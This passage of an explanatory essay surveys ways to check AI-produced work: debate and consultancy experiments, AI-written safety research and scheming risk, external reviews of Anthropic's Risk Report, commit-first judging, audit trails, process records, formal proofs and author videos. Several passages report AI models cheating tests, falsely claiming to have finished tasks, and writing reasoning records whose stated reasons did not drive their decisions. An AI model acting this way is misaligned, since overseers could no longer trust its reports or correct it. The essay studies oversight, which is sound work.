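A debate between AI systems gives the judge a rival account, which a single report lacks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the scheme in 2018 and showed that debaters could help a limited judge classify images more accurately. Debate works only if the judge generally finds true arguments more persuasive than false ones. Recchia and colleagues add that the judge should ideally have no opinion beforehand and not know which answer the AI favours. A reviewer who has just read a persuasive report already has an opinion and knows the AI's answer.

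The first experiments, two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, hid the text from the judge but not from the debaters. Judges in these experiments answered more accurately with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer. But the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so part of it probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise see.

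Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat in those experiments, because the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse as consultants became stronger, because the judges agreed with them more often.

In *open consultancy*, a term from Fabien Roger, the AI chooses which answer to defend. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time, which makes open consultancy a much harder baseline to beat. It is also closer to ordinary use, since the retailer's AI system argues for the figure it has settled on. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, using weak AI models as judges, and found smaller gains from debate than the hidden-text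 experiments had.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested oversight in four games, including debate. Oversight succeeded most often in debate when the gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system was the same. In all four games, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal compared debate with open consultancy on problems whose solutions a program can check. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must produce the right grid. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, the stronger model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution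 was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 70% on accuracy but only 41% on macro-F1. The table shows how many percentage points macro-F1 changed when debate replaced consultancy.

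| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

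The two small changes are not statistically significant. The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but it was still significant.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges' false-positive rates fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Consultancy had made judges more likely to agree in general. On the puzzles, a one-sided explanation helped them recognise right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

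Debate helped only in pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. The three judges that benefited had usually worked through the problem themselves, whether or not there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead, which left it choosing between two accounts without testing either.

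The rebuttals added almost nothing. When the researchers removed them and kept only the critic's opening statement, the three judges who had benefited from debate reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In these tests, debate amounted to a single good critique. Giving judges more one-sided argument by adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the coding problems.

Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions firmly, and the researchers did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. They also did not test reports, where a judge often can't check a claim by working through the problem. The critics erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. A critic that trusted the same blog post as the third cargo-bike report's author would make the same mistake, and the judge would get no rival account. An overseer could require the critic to object every time, but then the critic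 would also have to attack correct reports.

In 2025 Recchia and colleagues wrote that open consultancy was hard to beat reliably, based on their own experiments with people and Kenton and colleagues' experiments with AI judges. The newer results show that debate can beat it by a wide margin with AI judges on checkable problems, although it did not in two of five pairs. They do not show whether any scheme beats open consultancy when people judge a modern model.

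Roger's original version, in which the consultant is also trained to convince the judge, would be a harder test. Neither Recchia and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues used it.

### AI-produced research on AI safety

AI companies may eventually need these schemes to judge research on whether their next models are safe. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely the next model is to be *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

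Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they test it in other ways and judge how much the results mean. As evidence that experts can get such judgments wrong, Bowkis and colleagues cite the 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 ended that belief, so the example also shows later research correcting the mistake.

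Bowkis and colleagues accept that later research corrects many errors, but they say safety research can't rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. This is true of some errors but not all, because researchers can try a method on weaker models, where failure does little harm, and can learn from cases where a model that passed a safety test misbehaves in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Later research will therefore correct flawed methods in time unless they first fail on a model that is already capable of great harm.

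Bowkis and colleagues also expect preference training to concentrate the errors in AI-produced research where reviewers are least likely to notice them. That is sound in principle, but it concerns the share of errors that reviewers miss, not the number. Suppose 20 of 100 papers by people contain a serious error and reviewers catch ten of them, while eight of 100 papers by AI agents do and reviewers catch two. Reviewers miss a larger share of the AI agents' errors, but only six flawed AI papers pass review, compared with ten by people. If the agents write 500 papers at the same rates, 30 flawed ones pass. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-produced research could contain more errors after review than human research, and they don't measure this.

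Their evidence from existing models mostly concerns errors that people did catch. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task 29% of the time. A more worrying possibility is that AI agents make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test. The resulting research paper could still read well, because the fault would be in a file name.

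Even papers with no individual errors can together mislead if they depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and nobody has noticed.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 20%, and each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent results would lower the chance to about 0.02%. Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case the tests would be equally reassuring about a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. More papers of the same kind can never lower it below

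*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the initial chance of scheming and *q* is the chance that the assumption is false. With these figures, the limit is 2.4%. Testing the assumption would help far more. If that reduced *q* from 10% to 1%, the same ten papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.3%.

This part of the argument depends least on predictions about AI, because it follows from the need for independent evidence and applies to human research too. Reviewers can allow for a shared assumption they know about, and methods exist for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The danger comes from shared assumptions nobody has identified. Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these when the same model, or models with similar training, produce all the papers. They note that relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but that if an AI agent picks the papers,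 the reviewers have to trust its choice.

A further objection is that AI agents could train on easier tasks, where review works well, and perhaps carry the skill over to harder ones. Experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid or a program works, and people can judge some things reliably without being able to state their criteria, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that the skill carries over without a way to judge the harder tasks. They add that apparently clear-cut work, such as running a safety test, involves many small judgments about what to look for and how to present the findings.

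Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge work that experts can check, and giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Both experiments would show how often convincing research is wrong and which schemes help reviewers notice the errors.

### A safety assessment with evidence missing

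Outside reviewers already have to judge long safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 is 186 pages long, and one section uses eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One of these claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". How much stronger the arguments are together depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. One possible shared cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

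METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

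The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of only the public version could check whether the argument was consistent, and could know that Anthropic had withheld material, but they couldn't tell that the missing examples would weaken the case for the monitoring.

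Jurkovic and colleagues themselves judged a finished document. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted parts of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier METR review shows why a judge should assess the conclusion and the argument separately. In May, METR (2026) examined a different section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A judge who was asked only whether the risk was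 low would have said yes, which would have hidden the report's problems.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should be able to see the evidence, not just an evaluator's verdict. Cotra considers AI companies' current safety claims too general and imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra accepts that confidentiality will always limit this somewhat.

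Those limits were tight in METR's next reviews, published in November, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers of the published assessment can follow METR's reasoning, but have to trust its interpretation of evidence they can't see.

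## Checks that do not depend on how the document reads

A judge can compare a document with something outside it, such as an answer worked out separately, the original sources, a log of the work or the result of running a program. Smooth writing then does much less to make a wrong claim convincing, but each of these checks misses some kinds of error.

### Commit-first judging

In commit-first judging, the judge writes down its own answer and then accepts the model's answer only if the two match. Zhou tried this on the school maths problems that had produced the large judge-truth gap. When the judge was told to solve each problem itself but didn't have to write its answer first, it accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. When the same judge had to start by writing "My answer:" and filling it in, it accepted 1.2%, although it could see the model's answer in both cases. A judge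 from the Llama family accepted 3.5% when it had to write its answer first.

The method works because a judge that follows it can accept a wrong answer only by independently making the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on the problems that the other model got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem usually differ. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so a judge that is right 60% of the time would accept 40% of wrong answers.

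Zhou concludes from the 71.9% that seeing the other answer influenced the judge, because a judge working independently could not have exceeded 7%. This assumes that the judge actually solved the problems. Zhou's standard prompt listed the score before the explanation and limited the reply to 256 tokens. If the judge used that format here, it may have given a score without working anything out, and part of the improvement could come from making it do the work. Either way, telling the judge to check the answer was not enough.

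A judge that can't solve the task gains nothing from committing to its own answer first. In Zhou's test with 16 programs for each coding problem, sketching a solution first reduced the gap between the judge's assessments and the truth from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It raised the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. When an answer has to match the judge's own exactly, a weak judge also rejects every right answer it can't reproduce.

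People have the same problem outside their field. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. If they had been equally accurate on every question and had accepted only the model's answers that matched their first guess, they would have accepted 45% of the wrong answers and rejected 45% of the right ones.

Commit-first judging takes about as much computation as doing the task again. In one of Zhou's experiments, the judge could write 2,048 tokens when solving a problem itself, compared with 256 when only scoring an answer. The method can also provide the reward in training. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the reward no longer encouraged convincing errors, but the model's accuracy at maths hardly changed.

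Zhou's strict version needs final answers that match exactly, which two 30-page reports never will. The retailer could still use it for a few important numbers, such as annual sales, by looking them up before opening the report, much as DREAM's evaluator researches a question before reading. But a judge who looks up the figure in the same careless blog post will also commit to 160,000. The formula allows for this, because a judge who shares the author's sources may be much less accurate on the problems the author got wrong than on problems in general.

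### Tracing a claim to its sources

An auditor starts from the claim and works backwards. Rasheed and colleagues propose that AI research systems keep a trail of three kinds of entry for every claim. A source entry holds a link, a date and the relevant excerpt. A reasoning entry holds an inference, its type and the model that made it. A claim entry holds the statement and its place in the report. Connections between entries record whether one supports, contradicts or refines another, and how strongly a source supports a claim.

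Suppose page 12 of the third cargo-bike report values the German market at €800 million a year. The trail for that claim might look like this:

| Entry | Content | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The market is worth €800 million a year | Which entries it depends on |
| Reasoning | 160,000 bikes × €5,000 = €800 million | Whether the calculation is right |
| Source A | A price survey, with the sentence giving an average of €5,000 | Whether the survey covers the same kind of bike |
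| Source B | A trade blog, with the sentence giving sales of 160,000 | Whether the figure is for Germany and the right year |

If the blog's sentence is about Europe, the auditor has found the error in a minute or two. If the blog does give 160,000 for Germany, every step is supported and the claim passes the check. But the auditor now knows that an €800 million estimate depends on a blog, and can compare the blog's figure with the trade association's statistics. With sales of 60,000, the market is worth €300 million.

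The retailer can also follow the trail forward from Source B to see that the growth rate, the revenue forecast and the advice to open twelve shops all depend on it.

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures of how auditable a report is:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
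- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the system reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

A report based on the blog could score 100% for coverage and soundness. Contradiction transparency would help only if the system had also retrieved the association's figure, because otherwise it would have no conflict to report.

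At five minutes per claim, auditing 300 claims would take 25 hours, so most buyers would audit only the claims behind the main recommendation. Rasheed and colleagues say software can run some checks on the trail in milliseconds, but those checks can't establish that a source is right. Their paper is a proposal, and they have not tested whether reviewers with such a trail catch more errors.

### Records of the research process

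An audit trail covers what went into the report, while a process record can also show what the system left out. If the cargo-bike system opened the association's statistics, found the figure of 60,000 and omitted it, only a record of its work would show that. The working log in *ProReviewer* similarly revealed some errors.

*MiroEval* (2026), by the MiroMind team, which builds AI research systems, compared such records with the finished reports. It gave 13 systems 70 text-only research tasks and gave ten of them another 30 with attachments such as images and spreadsheets. An AI judge divided each record into steps, extracted the main findings and compared them with those in the report. Other AI judges scored the report's quality and checked its claims against the web and any attachments.

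On the text-only tasks, the systems scored between 60 and 87 out of 100 for carrying their findings over into the report. They scored between 37 and 63 for whether the report's conclusions had support in the record, and every system scored lower on this measure than on the first.

The table shows some of the text-only scores. Factuality is the average share of a report's claims that the judge confirmed.

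| System | Report quality | Factuality | Conclusions supported by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.7 | 65.4 | 46.8 |
| Manus-1.6-Max | 55.4 | 72.6 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 73.8 | 83.3 | 59.0 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

Kimi's reports had some of the highest quality scores but one of the lowest factuality scores. About 11% of its claims were wrong, and the judge couldn't verify another 23%. Manus's reports had the lowest quality scores, but the judge confirmed more of their claims.

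The quality of a system's process seems to predict factuality better than the quality of its report does. Across the 13 systems, factuality correlates at about 0.85 with the overall process score, but only 0.51 with report quality. Without MiroMind's own three systems, which placed first, third and fourth overall, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.23. The sample is small, AI judges produced all the scores, and part of the process score depends on the report.

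A low score for how well the record supports a conclusion is also hard to interpret, because the system may have made the conclusion up or drawn on something it learned in training, which leaves no search or web page in the log. Rasheed and colleagues point out that logs list the queries, the papers and the code that ran, but not why the system took a result to support its claim. Running the system again doesn't recover the reason, because the model may choose differently the second time.

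In their example, the AI system presented a training method as more efficient, but the logs showed that the method needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The logs didn't show why the system called this an improvement, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

A record can be misleading as well as incomplete. Software around the model can log which pages it opened, and the model has little chance to embellish that log. But if the model writes its own account of its reasoning, it can give reasons that didn't affect its decision. If developers then reward accounts that look careful, training could improve how the records look, just as it does with the reports. Records are also long and repetitive, so somebody still has to read them or trust an AI model's summary.

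### Running and proving

Running a program shows what it does, no matter how its code reads. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one, so it can miss errors that occur only on other inputs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students tried a few simple tests and approved wrong programs that passed them.

*Fuzzing* goes further by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. But a program can charge a customer twice without crashing and, like the third cargo-bike report, show no sign that anything is wrong. Programmers call such mistakes *logic bugs*, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

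A *formal proof* can cover every input a program might receive. Somebody first writes a *specification*, which states in a precise language what the program must do. A person or an AI model then writes the proof as code, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules, so a persuasive style doesn't help a proof pass. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

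When a computer has checked a proof, people don't need to read the proof to verify it. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. A reader of the new proof mainly needs to check that the theorem at the end is the right one, namely that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2.

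Stating what a piece of software should do is much harder. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs no longer require years of expert effort. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into specifications, wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

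EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). This does not show that the 123 libraries are correct, because a library that decodes images could run without any of these failures and still return the wrong picture. For one piece of software, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, OpenNET reports the stronger result that the code follows the published standard.

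Errors can also lie outside the part that a proof covers. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a different version of zlib, which came with proofs in the language Lean. According to the extract in jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. The programmer found two bugs outside the proofs, one in the software that runs Lean programs.

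The checker can also have bugs. In a June presentation, the developers of Lean (2026) note that disagreements between independent checkers expose errors that a single checker would miss. A proof may also depend on axioms, which Lean's checker accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation therefore listed what the proofs assumed separately from what they established when it reviewed proofs about SP1, a system for showing cryptographically that a program ran correctly.

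People therefore still have to read some of the work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. Nobody has to read the proof, but a person must decide whether the 26,000 lines describe the right properties and the real processor. Those lines would fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page, and a wrong specification, like a wrong report, can read smoothly.

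Rerunning the cargo-bike report's spreadsheet would catch a mistake in the forecast, and a formal proof could establish that the forecast follows from sales of 160,000. But neither check would show that actual sales were 60,000.

### Questioning the author

An author who understands a piece of work can usually explain why each part is there. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, checks this for its 2027 meeting by requiring a video of an author explaining each submission. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC also requires authors to put their names on their submissions, makes the submissions public, and limits each author to five.

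STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. A human author must be visible and do the talking, though AI may help with the slides. If no video arrives by the deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

The video tests whether an author can explain the work, not whether the work is correct. An author may understand a proof well and still have missed the same gap as everyone else. An author may also have learned the explanation from the AI model that wrote the proof, and will then repeat the model's mistake in the talk. The rules partly separate the two questions. Reviewers still judge mainly the paper, and authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

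A recording is also a weaker check than a conversation, because the author can rehearse it and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step holds. A fluent speaker may impress reviewers just as fluent text does. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but lets them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A correct paper could therefore be rejected because its author explains things badly. STOC's separate reason for the rule is that people attend the conference to hear authors who can answer questions.

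The videos create work for both authors and reviewers. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes per video, having one committee member watch each submission's video would take about 694 hours in total, or seven hours for each of the 99 members. But watching is optional, and STOC expects reviewers to do it mainly when they suspect that the authors don't understand their paper.

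The retailer's report has no human author to question, but the retailer can ask the AI system where the sales figure came from, and an honest answer would name the blog. If a consultant supplied the report, the retailer could ask the consultant instead, and even "I don't know, the system found it" would be a useful answer.

### What each check can catch

The table compares the checks on four types of error. In a "wrong question" error, the work answers something other than what its user needs to know.

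| Check | False fact | Invalid step | Omission | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first judging | If the judge can find the fact | If it changes the answer | If it changes the answer | No |
| Claim-level audit | If the source doesn't support it | If the trail includes the step | If the system found conflicting sources | No |
| Process record | If it reveals a poor source | If it includes the step | If it includes what the system left out | If it shows the work drifting from the task |
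| Tests | No, if the fact is an input | If a test covers it | If a test covers the missing case | No |
| Formal proof | No, if the fact is an assumption | Yes | If the specification requires what is missing | No |
| Questioning the author | If the author can't say where it came from | If the author can't explain it | If the questioner thinks to ask | If the author can't say why the question matters |

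False facts and invalid steps take the least judgment to identify, because a reviewer can check them against a source or a rule. Formal proof is the strongest check on an invalid step, but most arguments in a market report can't be written in a form that a proof checker accepts. For example, a reviewer still has to weigh evidence to decide whether city subsidies caused a jump in sales.

Checking for omissions takes more judgment. A checklist or specification can help only with gaps its author foresaw. A process record may show that the system dropped a source, but somebody still has to decide whether the source mattered.

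A wrong question is the hardest of the four to catch, because most of these checks do not test the question itself. Suppose the retailer finds the false figure and orders a corrected report that uses 60,000 throughout. Even if every source supports its claim and every calculation is right, the report will still be about the German market. The decision to open twelve shops depends instead on whether people in twelve particular towns will buy the bikes.
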